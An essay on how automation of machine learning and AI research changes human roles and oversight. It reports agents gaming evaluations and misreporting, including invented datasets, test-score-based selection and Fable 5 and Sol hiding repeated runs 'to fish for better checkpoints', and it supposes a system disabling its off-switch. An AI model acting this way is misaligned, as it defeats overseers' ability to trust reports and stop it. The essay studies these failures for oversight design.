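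Even a correct measure gives inflated results when a system uses it to choose between many models. Suppose the hospital's system builds 1,000 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, and scores them on 1,000 validation cases. Each score will differ a little from 85 per cent by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0113, or 1.13 percentage points.

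Most of the scores will fall within about two points of the truth, but the system reports only the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 scores lies on average about 3.24 standard errors above the truth:

3.24 × 1.13 ≈ 3.7 percentage points.

The winner therefore appears about 88.7 per cent accurate, although it is no better than the others. If an analyst tried only ten models by hand, the best score would be inflated by about 1.7 points on average. A faster search makes this problem worse, even if the software contains no mistakes.

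In practice the models' errors are correlated, because all the models are scored on the same validation cases and similar models tend to fail on the same patients. An unusually easy set of cases raises all the scores together and gives no model an advantage. Only the part of the error that differs between models can create a lucky winner. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 3.7 points to about 2.6, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 1.2. Real models also differ in quality, so the winner of a real search usually wins partly on merit.

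A test set that played no part in the search exposes the inflation. On 1,000 new cases, the winner's score will usually fall between about 82.7 and 87.3 per cent, because its luck on the validation cases doesn't carry over. Some automated systems are designed with this separation. *SAGE-Loop* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an AutoML system in which a language model writes code, runs it and corrects it after errors or poor results. The system may use training and validation results to revise its instructions and choose models, but never the test data.

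The protection lasts only while the test set stays out of the search. If the hospital dislikes the test result, asks for another 1,000 models and tests the new winner on the same cases, it is now using the test set to choose models as well. For this reason, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) says that researchers should use a test set only once, for the final evaluation. File permissions can keep an agent away from the data, but a person has to decide when the search is over and resist reopening it.

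People also have to decide how to split the data into training and test sets. Splitting the hospital's hourly rows at random could put a patient's ninth hour in the training set and the tenth in the test set. A model could then score well by recognising that patient. The hospital should keep all of a patient's rows in the same set, and testing on patients from a later period would be better still.

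Autoresearch has a milder version of the selection problem. Its agent compared 700 experiments using the same validation score, and some gains in this kind of search are very small. *AutoScientists* records one improvement that lowered the score by 0.00108, or about a tenth of 1 per cent. The agents there took the sensible precaution of first running the unmodified program to estimate how much the score varied by chance. Karpathy's trial on a larger model suggests that autoresearch's gains were not just luck, because a set of lucky changes would be unlikely to speed up that model's training by 11 per cent.

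But a sealed test set can't correct a badly chosen measure. Version 7 of the hospital's model would pass, because doctors order blood-gas tests for the patients in the test set too. Passing would show that the model predicts deterioration accurately, but not that it does so early enough to help.

### What automated research systems get wrong

Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two automated research systems that can go from a task description to a finished paper, follow the usual rules of good experiments. The researchers invented a task that the underlying language models could not have seen in training. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, and the researchers looked for four kinds of error.

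In a test for convenient benchmark choices, each system had to choose four of 20 data sets on which to evaluate its method. The sets varied in difficulty, but their names did not show it. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82 per cent of the time, whatever their order. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18 per cent of the time when it had only the names, and 47 per cent when it also had the best previous score on each set, since high scores revealed which sets were easy.

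Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training or selection of a model. To detect it, the researchers reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so a model without leakage should not score much above 80 or 70 per cent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97 to 100 per cent in four runs, and its code showed it had used smaller or invented data sets instead of the ones it had received. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. The finished papers did not always disclose these substitutions.

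To test whether the two systems misused metrics, the researchers supplied two equally valid measures and arranged the errors in the test labels so that one would give a better score than the other. They found no sign that either system favoured the measure with the better score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures. With one measure listed first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, but with the order reversed it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 used neither measure in about 40 per cent of its runs and substituted others, such as the training loss.

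Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory for selective reporting. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and choose which to develop or report. The researchers gave them sets of five candidates, ranked by their training and validation results. In one version the test results followed the same ranking, and in the other the researchers reversed only the test results, so the lowest-ranked candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate in the first version but chose it 49 per cent of the time in the second. Agent Laboratory chose it 1 per cent of the time in the first and 10 per cent in the second.

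The last result is the clearest failure. Rejecting a model because it did well in validation but badly on the test turns the test set into validation data, even though a researcher might reasonably distrust such a model. The design of the two systems is also at fault, because it shows test scores to the component that picks the winner. Developers can fix this by withholding those scores, as SAGE-Loop does. The other errors look more like carelessness than cheating, but either would mislead readers of the finished paper.

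The study covers only two systems from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer of these errors. Its findings about detection may stay relevant for longer. Luo and colleagues used a language model to check projects for each kind of error, with 200 examples per error, half of them flawed. With only the finished paper, its accuracy was 51 per cent, about the same as chance. Accuracy rose to 74 per cent when the model also had the code and the full logs. This supports the recommendation that supervisors review the entire workflow and not just its output, though the auditor was a model and the researchers had planted some of the errors.

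Given the code and logs, the auditor caught 78 per cent of the flawed examples but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten contained a given error, the auditor would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about eight of those would contain the error. Someone would still have to read the code and logs to find out which eight.

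## Which roles remain when the system also helps to define the problem?

In the open-ended environments that Khuat and colleagues describe, people still decide what to predict and why, but the system supplies the relevant background knowledge.

Suppose a new infectious disease reaches the hospital. Its patients seem stable until shortly before they need intensive care, a pattern absent from the five years of records. A system built for well-defined problems would retrain on the new cases, but it would keep the old definition of deterioration and use only the same kinds of data. A system that could take context into account could find out what other hospitals were measuring in such patients, propose a new feature, and warn the staff not to rely on its scores for these patients in the meantime. The staff would still decide what the model should predict.

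### A goal in place of a specification

People would no longer have to define problems so precisely. In one example from Khuat and colleagues, a user enters only "prediction", "bushfire" and "USA". The system looks up related terms, turns them into column headings for a data set, and perhaps fills the columns with public data. If it has already built a bushfire model for Australia, it starts from that. In a more ambitious example, an investor gives the system a mixed portfolio and asks it to make as much money as possible in one year, and it works out its own sub-objectives.

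Khuat and colleagues still count this as human problem formulation, though in looser terms. But the investor's request doesn't specify how much money he can afford to lose or whether his wealth must last beyond month twelve. The system has to make assumptions about both before it can search, so it also helps to formulate the problem. The same would happen if the hospital's medical director typed "warn us in time about patients who are getting worse". "In time" could mean two hours or twelve, and longer warnings usually bring more false alarms. If she sees only the finished model, she may never learn that the system chose the warning time. Part of her job is therefore to find the constraints that the system filled in and decide whether she agrees with them.

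### Collaborating and explaining

Khuat and colleagues expect people to give fewer instructions and collaborate more. Their example is Dreamcatcher, a drafting tool from the software company Autodesk. A designer who wants a chair enters the materials, function and cost, and the tool generates many designs, so she no longer drafts them herself. She marks what she likes and dislikes, the tool adapts, and she decides whether to approve the result.

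A system could learn people's values from choices like hers. Suppose the hospital's system offers two models. One raises 40 alerts a day and misses two deteriorating patients, and the other raises 15 alerts and misses five. If the staff vote for the first, the system can infer that they will accept 25 extra alerts to catch three more patients, or about eight alerts per patient. It could then apply that ratio elsewhere. But the ratio reflects only the preferences of those who voted. The extra alerts add to nurses' work, and the missed ones harm patients, who have no vote. Khuat and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build human values into such a system, partly because values differ between groups and cultures.

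They also adopt two new job titles from earlier research. An "explainer" understands both the technology and the field, and explains the system's behaviour to others. After a self-driving car crashes, for instance, software may show why the car braked late, but someone has to put this in context for the insurer and the police. A "sustainer" tries to prevent harm by reviewing the explainers' risk analyses, checking data and results against fairness standards, and sometimes checking that the system respects users' privacy. Both jobs combine roles that already exist around a pipeline, mainly monitoring, auditing and answering for the result.

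### Why labour would move towards containing risk

Most of the other predictions concern what people do when the system goes wrong. Problem constraints define a system's task and limit the harm it can cause. A Go program, for example, can lose a game but do little other harm. Once a system chooses its own sub-objectives and data, its supervisors can no longer list the likely failures in advance. Khuat and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from strangers on Twitter and ended up denying the Holocaust.

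They therefore expect people to monitor these systems frequently and in real time, with further audits by a body independent of the developers. They also expect emergency procedures, which they describe as a "big red button". But a system that runs for a long time could learn that being switched off lowers its score, and then disable the button or hide what it is doing. A full restart can also discard what the system has learned. One proposal they cite would move the system into a simulated environment when someone presses the button, so that it keeps running but can't affect the real world.

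Tests can catch a problem before any person notices it, so Khuat and colleagues expect people to put much more effort into writing them. But a test suite covers only the failures its writers thought of. The hospital could test how its system handles a broken thermometer or a missing laboratory feed, but before the new disease arrived, nobody would have known to test for stable-looking patients who suddenly collapse.

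Some of the labour for this would come from people who no longer have to define problems in detail. Khuat and colleagues think it foreseeable that organisations will use the time they save to reduce risk, and they hope that automating context understanding will save more work than it creates. But a doctor who used to spend time defining deterioration may not be able to write software tests.

### Context understanding arrived by a different route

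Khuat and colleagues thought a system would probably need an added reasoning component to understand context. They drew on a psychological theory that separates fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Ordinary machine learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, resembles the fast kind. The new component would supply the slow kind by storing general knowledge as symbols and reasoning from it with logic.

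Suppose a model that predicts people's social class from their yearly spending has to work in a new country. The same amount of money buys more or less there, so the old patterns fail. Ordinary AutoML would search through a vast number of possible transformations of the data. A system that used some knowledge of economics would first adjust the spending for local prices.

In 2022 they described the reasoning ability of language models as poor, but they declined to back any single forecast and allowed that understanding might emerge from complex systems without a purpose-built module. Later developments were closer to that alternative. A language-model agent can take a loosely worded task and fill in much of the context from what the model learned in training. The reasoning component was meant to do this work, though whether it amounts to understanding is disputed.

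The predictions about monitoring, emergency overrides, testing, values and responsibility still hold despite this mistake, because they depend on the system choosing its own sub-objectives, not on how it reasons. The explainer's job changes more. Khuat and colleagues expected symbolic reasoning to be relatively easy to follow, since each conclusion would come from stated premises. An agent can also write out its reasons, but its final report may leave out the ones that mattered, so an explainer needs the logs as well.

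Agents in 2026 accept vague goals but still fail at many technical tasks, so people have to check the engineering and the assumptions at the same time. Khuat and colleagues were also wrong about the order of events, because they thought systems would probably master the technical stages before they became any good at context. On that forecast, people would have left data engineering and model development by the time a system could accept a vague goal.

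Khuat and colleagues suggested that a model of the world's contexts would cost so much to build that many systems would share one. This part of their forecast fits language models surprisingly well, since thousands of agents now run on the same few. If one of those models tends to equate "deterioration" with "transfer to intensive care", the same mistake could turn up in every hospital that uses it.

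### How much AI research does AI lead?

AI research is a good place to test these predictions because nobody can fully specify a better training method before finding it. Supervisors there are also experts in what they supervise, so they should cope better than a ward manager would.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. It says Claude "leads" a piece of work (level AL4) if Claude does most of it under human supervision. Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to the prime minister, puts the share of work at this level at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Over 90 per cent of the work involved AI substantially, whether or not Claude led it. Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development of new models.

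Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model judging from written records might credit Claude with leading a project because Claude wrote nearly all the code, even if two researchers had settled the important question over lunch. It might also miss work that Claude did in a conversation nobody saved. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss, but the exact share is less certain, and it doesn't measure how closely people supervised the work.

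Leading a task also differs from choosing it. According to AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Khuat and colleagues predicted a similar division, in which the system handles more of the context and people decide the purpose of the work.

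Some of that judgement may be moving to the agents too. Gentic.news summarises a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which a model and a person each chose the next step in a research session. The best model's choice was better in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and in 64 per cent by April 2026. People kept an advantage in choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends. If that holds, the case for having a person guide each step of the search is weakening, but there is still good reason to have one decide when to abandon it.

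### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is closer to full automation of well-defined problems than to work in an open-ended environment.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), uses internal measurements to estimate how often agents finish research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents working alone still failed more than half the time at tasks far shorter than those in the intern's definition. OpenAI describes people as a core part of its research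 loop.

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The effect could be large because success rates vary widely between types of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks researchers delegate and inference code the rest, the overall success rate would be about 30 per cent. If monitoring grew to four tenths, the overall rate would rise to about 47 per cent, even if the agents got no better at either type of task.

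Monitoring is also the work Khuat and colleagues expected people to take up. But watching a training run for crashes and strange numbers is a fairly well-defined task, much like the one AutoRL's agents performed. Watching the agents themselves is harder, because a supervisor has to judge whether the work was worth doing and whether the agents reported it honestly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

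People can give each agent only limited attention. According to Infobae, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. If a working day is eight hours, that is about 46 hours of activity, and a researcher who spent a full eight-hour shift monitoring it would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour. At that ratio, a person can't monitor everything in real time. The researcher has to sample the work, read summaries or rely on monitoring by exception, which means looking only at cases that an alarm or filter has flagged.

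### Who has the ideas?

The best evidence for collaboration comes from OpenAI researchers' accounts of how they developed two recent models. Infobae reports that for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers responsible for the initial stage of training credited people with every core idea and said agents only helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers on the same stage said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

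Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models. These accounts depend on memory, and most researchers would rather credit a person than the software with a good idea. Even so, the change between the two models resembles the exchange between the Dreamcatcher tool and its designer, except that here the person sometimes had the idea first and the software improved it.

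The researchers disagreed about how long people would keep their lead. One had no confidence that it would last. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They also said that agents produced low-quality work that someone had to review closely before using it at a larger scale.

### Has labour moved to containing risk?

At OpenAI, some effort has moved in the direction that Khuat and colleagues forecast. Between January and September 2026, the documented working weeks that researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to both new hires and existing staff who moved across. Growth also picked up significantly after the company's response to a security incident in July. Khuat and colleagues expected the shift to come from freed-up time,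 but OpenAI also had to recruit, and the incident seems to have prompted some of the increase.

At Anthropic, labour has moved towards checking because writing code has sped up more than reviewing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, which holds that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts determine the total time. If a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, an agent that writes it ten times faster cuts the total from five hours to one hour and 24 minutes, and review grows from a fifth of the time to over two thirds. Reviewers become more important without anyone having decided that they should. Review also becomes the obvious place to save more time, so the same pressure could later move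 people out of checking.

Khuat and colleagues also predicted a public debate over whether to blame the theorist, the developer, the user, the machine or nobody at all. So far governments have talked more about control than about blame. The 10 Downing Street press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

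Nearly all the evidence about work inside these companies comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this information as patchy and voluntarily disclosed. The experts disagreed about how far AI research would be automated, and the report warns that better data might not resolve the disagreement, because each side interprets new results using different assumptions about how research works.

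### Can agents do the research without people?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested this from outside the companies. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The agent has to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

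The human technique in this first version was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each. Neither had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had access to the internet. The evaluation compares the agent's gain over a strong existing method with SDPO's gain:

share of the gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

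The best agent, Sol, achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain over the baseline, equivalent to scoring 51.5 if the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60. Owen and Bye reached this figure by comparing scores after similar amounts of time and leaving out improvements that didn't come from Sol's method. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower. Even the 15 per cent seems to have come from copying techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

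Both agents nevertheless submitted reports that implied success. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely, as when a search picks the best of many equally good models. The agents' working transcripts showed that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both also wrote little about the existing work behind their methods. A reviewer who read only the reports could have approved a useless technique, but the transcripts contained much of the information needed to reject it.

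Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still failed to match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. By contrast, Anthropic reports that models went from about 20 per cent success on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. In that test, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. Turning an idea into working code is less well defined than rerunning existing code and leaves many more choices open, so people are still useful for that work even after someone has had the idea.

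InnovationEval has so far compared a handful of models with a single human technique, and a different technique might have suited the agents better. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, since most human researchers would not match a successful published method on request. The agents' failure to match it doesn't mean they contribute little to ordinary research.

These limits may not last. *AI #193*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing for its share offering that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies write such warnings to inform investors about risks, so this one describes what could happen rather than reporting a measurement.

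### The hospital in all three situations

The table below applies the three situations to the hospital. Under full automation, the system could run without people, but they appear in the later stages because the hospital wants their checks. In the open-ended column, the system proposes changes to the problem and people decide on them. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support a larger role for the system. If the hospital used one of today's agents, it would also need an analyst to check the technical work that the table assigns to the system.

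| Stage | Partial automation | Full automation of a well-defined problem | Open-ended environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation and context understanding | Clinicians and analysts define deterioration, choose the warning time and limit false alarms | Clinicians and analysts do the same work, and have to finish it before the system starts | The medical director states the goal; the system proposes definitions and revises them when a new disease appears; clinicians accept or reject each proposal and set the limit on false alarms |
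| Data engineering | Analysts clean the records and build features with software; nurses explain odd entries | The system prepares the data; a clinician checks for features such as the blood-gas test | The system also looks for new sources of data; a privacy officer decides which ones it may use |
| Model development | An analyst restricts the search, starts it and compares the results | The system builds and selects the model; an analyst guards the sealed test set; clinicians judge the result by criteria they set beforehand | The system also divides the goal into separate prediction tasks; analysts and clinicians write tests for situations that the records don't contain |
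| Deployment | Engineers connect the model to the wards; the safety officer approves its release | The system installs the model after the safety officer approves it | The safety officer also approves any change in what an alert means; engineers and nurses rehearse working with the system switched off |
| Monitoring and maintenance | The safety officer tracks missed patients; analysts decide when to retrain | The system detects drift and retrains; the safety officer reviews the results; doctors override individual scores | The system flags patients unlike any it has seen; a person on duty can suspend it at any hour; an explainer tells doctors and families why an alert failed; the medical director answers for the outcome |

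## Why might oversight matter more as systems need less help?

In the hospital's fully automated pipeline, the safety officer still approves each release and an analyst still guards the test set, even though the system could run without them. Karpathy would remove people from such steps wherever an objective measure exists. Khuat and colleagues think people are unlikely ever to give up supervisory oversight, partly because the acceptable error rate depends on the setting. People may tolerate disliking 40 per cent of the songs a service recommends, but hardly anyone would accept a 20 per cent false-positive rate in recommended criminal convictions.

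That explains why some systems need more oversight than others, but not why the need should grow as a system improves. There are five possible reasons for this growth: a more capable system produces more output to check, people trust it with bigger decisions, its errors can carry over into later models, it pursues a badly specified goal more effectively, and its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to step in.

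### The oversight gap

The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs, which Chan and colleagues call its oversight demand, and the oversight it gets. Extra oversight capacity narrows the gap only if the organisation uses it.

Nobody can measure these quantities directly. Oversight also takes time and money, so people who weigh those differently will disagree about how much a process needs. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking what raises or lowers the demand for oversight, not its absolute level. They list ways in which automating AI research could widen or narrow the gap.

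| | Narrows the gap | Widens the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight demand | AI systems may make fewer errors than people | AI systems may make more errors, because of limited ability, tampered training data or gaming of the measure of success; they produce more work to review; faster progress raises the stakes of each decision |
| Oversight capacity and oversight achieved | People have more time for checking; AI systems leave detailed records; companies can monitor agents continuously; AI tools help with the checking | Results become harder to understand; companies employ fewer researchers; those who remain lose detailed knowledge of the code, work in a hurry, or give agents instructions without watching what they do |

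The time that automation saves can go toward oversight or toward work that needs more of it. If an agent saves a researcher two hours a day, she can spend them reviewing its work or starting more agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use the time to advance capabilities, which would further raise the demand for oversight.

The gap also depends on whose oversight we mean. If a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities, with few colleagues able to object. Society's oversight of this group could shrink even if the group controlled its agents perfectly.

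### More output to check

At a hypothetical company, reviewers can check 200 software changes a day and catch 60 per cent of the faults in the changes they check. The company replaces its coding agent with one that makes half as many faults per change but produces five times as many changes.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that are faulty | 4% | 2% |
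| Faulty changes | 8 | 20 |
| Faulty changes among the 200 checked | 8 | 4 |
| Faults caught | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Faults that escape | 3.2 | 17.6 |

The fractions are daily averages. In general, if an agent makes N changes a day, a share p of them faulty, and reviewers can check C changes and catch a share d of the faults they see, then

escaped faults = p × (N − d × min(N, C)),

where min(N, C) is the smaller of the two numbers. The example assumes that reviewers choose changes at random, that their catch rate stays at 60 per cent, that every unchecked change goes live, and that all faults are equally harmful.

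The increase comes from the higher volume of changes. If the company had kept to 200 changes a day, the newer agent would have cut escaped faults to 1.6. An approval gate would have the same effect, since only the 200 checked changes could go live, but the company would then lose the other 800.

With all 1,000 changes going live, it would be hard to get back to 3.2 escaped faults. The newer agent's fault rate would have to fall to about 0.36 per cent, making the agent eleven times as reliable as the older one instead of twice as reliable. Reviewers miss 40 per cent of the faults they see, so eight faults would still escape if there were five times as many reviewers, or if a perfect filter sent every faulty change to the existing ones. An automated checker could reach 3.2 if it removed about 82 per cent of the faults before the reviewers took their sample.

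But the share of changes that contain an escaped fault is also a reasonable measure, and it barely moves, from 1.6 to 1.76 per cent, while the company gets five times as much work done. That may be worthwhile for a music service. On a hospital ward, where each fault could harm a different patient, the total matters more.

The reviewers also catch half as many faults per day as before, because faults are rarer in what they see, even as more faults escape. The volume argument therefore supports better safeguards, but not necessarily more of the same review.

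### Higher stakes per decision

The total harm from escaped faults is their number multiplied by the average harm per fault. Suppose the newer agent improved until only 0.2 per cent of its 1,000 changes were faulty. About 1.8 faults would escape each day, fewer than the original 3.2. But if each did twice as much harm as before, the total harm would be higher.

Stakes can rise because people give a reliable system more important work. The hospital might first use its model to sort a list that a nurse reads anyway, then, after it performs well for two years, let it decide who gets a monitored bed. The hospital could also keep a model that needs little help on low-stakes work, or on decisions that staff can easily reverse.

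Chan and colleagues describe a less avoidable reason that oversight could matter more. If automation speeds up AI research, one decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today. They note that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen the speed-up. Even if they are right, it would make sense to spend more time on the few decisions that matter most and leave routine changes to lighter checks.

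### Errors that carry over into later models

One model's output often becomes part of the next model's training. An agent may write the script that cleans the data, label the examples, or generate artificial ones, which Chan and colleagues describe as increasingly important to AI development. Suppose an agent's cleaning script drops every patient transferred from another hospital. Each model trained on the cleaned data will lack information about those patients, however well its training goes.

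The number of models an agent's error affects depends on how long the error takes to find and how often new models are trained. If staff need 12 weeks to find the error and train a new model every 26 weeks, it will usually affect one model at most. If the system instead trains a new model every two weeks, the error will affect about six, even though the agent's error rate is the same.

Faster cycles can also expose an error sooner, because each new model gives staff more results to examine. If the system trains models thirteen times as often and staff find errors thirteen times as fast, an error spreads no further than before. Errors in the evaluation are the least likely to surface this way, since the system keeps choosing models that score well on the faulty test. The argument that oversight matters more is therefore strongest for shared data and scoring code, and weak for an experiment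 that nobody builds on.

### Goals that were specified badly

A fault rate usually counts departures from the specification. If the specification is wrong, a change can pass every check and still do harm, and making the system more reliable won't fix that. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants. Designers who considered operators unreliable tried to remove them, but the designers' own errors remained in the system and could be a major source of trouble. She had few figures on such errors because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

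A better search does not always make a bad measure more harmful. Suppose each candidate model's score is the sum of its true value and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of ten candidates will score about 2.2 on average, with half of that coming from true value and half from error. The best-scoring of 1,000 will average about 4.6, split the same way. The larger search finds a model that is about twice as good, at 2.3 instead of 1.1, but the error in its score is also about twice as large.

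The danger is greater when the easiest way to raise the score lowers the true value, as in the model that reduced infections by withdrawing care from infected people. A strong search would probably find that policy, even if a weaker one might not. The hospital would need someone who knows what the model is for, such as a nurse who can see that its alerts come too late, because checking more of the system's code against its specification wouldn't help.

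### Operators who lose skill and awareness

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, where automatic controls keep quantities such as temperature and pressure at set levels. Automation left the operator to watch the controls and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when the controls failed. She argued that automation made both tasks harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, and they have little idea what the process has been doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes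 before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

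People may be unable to check the computer's individual decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". If a plant uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than people can, and do so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate in the first place, it is unclear why the operator's should override the computer's.

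She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen with machine-learning pipelines. An analyst who spent ten years building models by hand may distrust the blood-gas feature at once, while a successor who has only ever approved finished models may not. So the systems that need intervention least often may need the most spending on training.

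Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, brought decades of such research together in a 2017 model of how people oversee autonomous systems. Its central concept is situation awareness, which means knowing the state of the surroundings, the task and the automation well enough to predict what will happen next. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) says that people pay less attention to a system they trust, and that people who only watch take in less than people who act. Both effects lower situation awareness, so operators are slow to detect a problem and work out what is happening. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when they have to, which Endsley calls the automation conundrum. She thinks designers can reduce the effect, for example by choosing which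 parts of a task to automate and by showing clearly what the system is doing and will do next.

Google's self-driving test cars in California (later Waymo's) drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. A disengagement is when the automated driving stops and a person takes control. At 30 miles an hour, a safety driver would have had to stay ready through about 41 uneventful hours between disengagements in 2015 and about 187 in 2017.

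This argument is about how ready people are, and it doesn't follow that total harm will rise. Suppose an operator catches 60 per cent of failures and misses 40 per cent. If he lost all his skill, he would miss all of them, or two and a half times as many. But if the system also failed less than two fifths as often, fewer failures would go uncaught, provided that the workload and the stakes stayed the same.

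However, the failures that remain may be harder to catch. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley says biases become harder to recognise as systems become more advanced, whereas anyone can see the bias in an image generator that keeps drawing doctors as men. Her article *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) concludes that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI.

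In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) extend the concern to AI research. According to the Greek news site Infocom, they warn that people who withdraw from the research process may lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Several of the group hold senior posts at AI companies, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

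### Does the trade-off hold outside the laboratory?

Researchers disagree about how far Endsley's conundrum applies to skilled people in complex jobs. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their earlier analysis of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation (DOA). A higher degree improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They admit that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

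Because of that gap, Jamieson and Skraaning question in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether the existing data can guide the design of such workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room, where a computer helped the operators carry out test procedures. They found no sign that more automation worsened the operators' performance when something failed.

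Wickens and colleagues reply that the nuclear study tested a failure of the plant rather than of the automation. A valve stuck, but the computer helping the operators kept working, so more help from it could well have been useful. They add that the study had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They consider the question open for real workplaces, which seems fair. In a machine-learning pipeline, the most important failure is often the agent's own mistake, and the nuclear study didn't test the equivalent.

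### The case for less oversight

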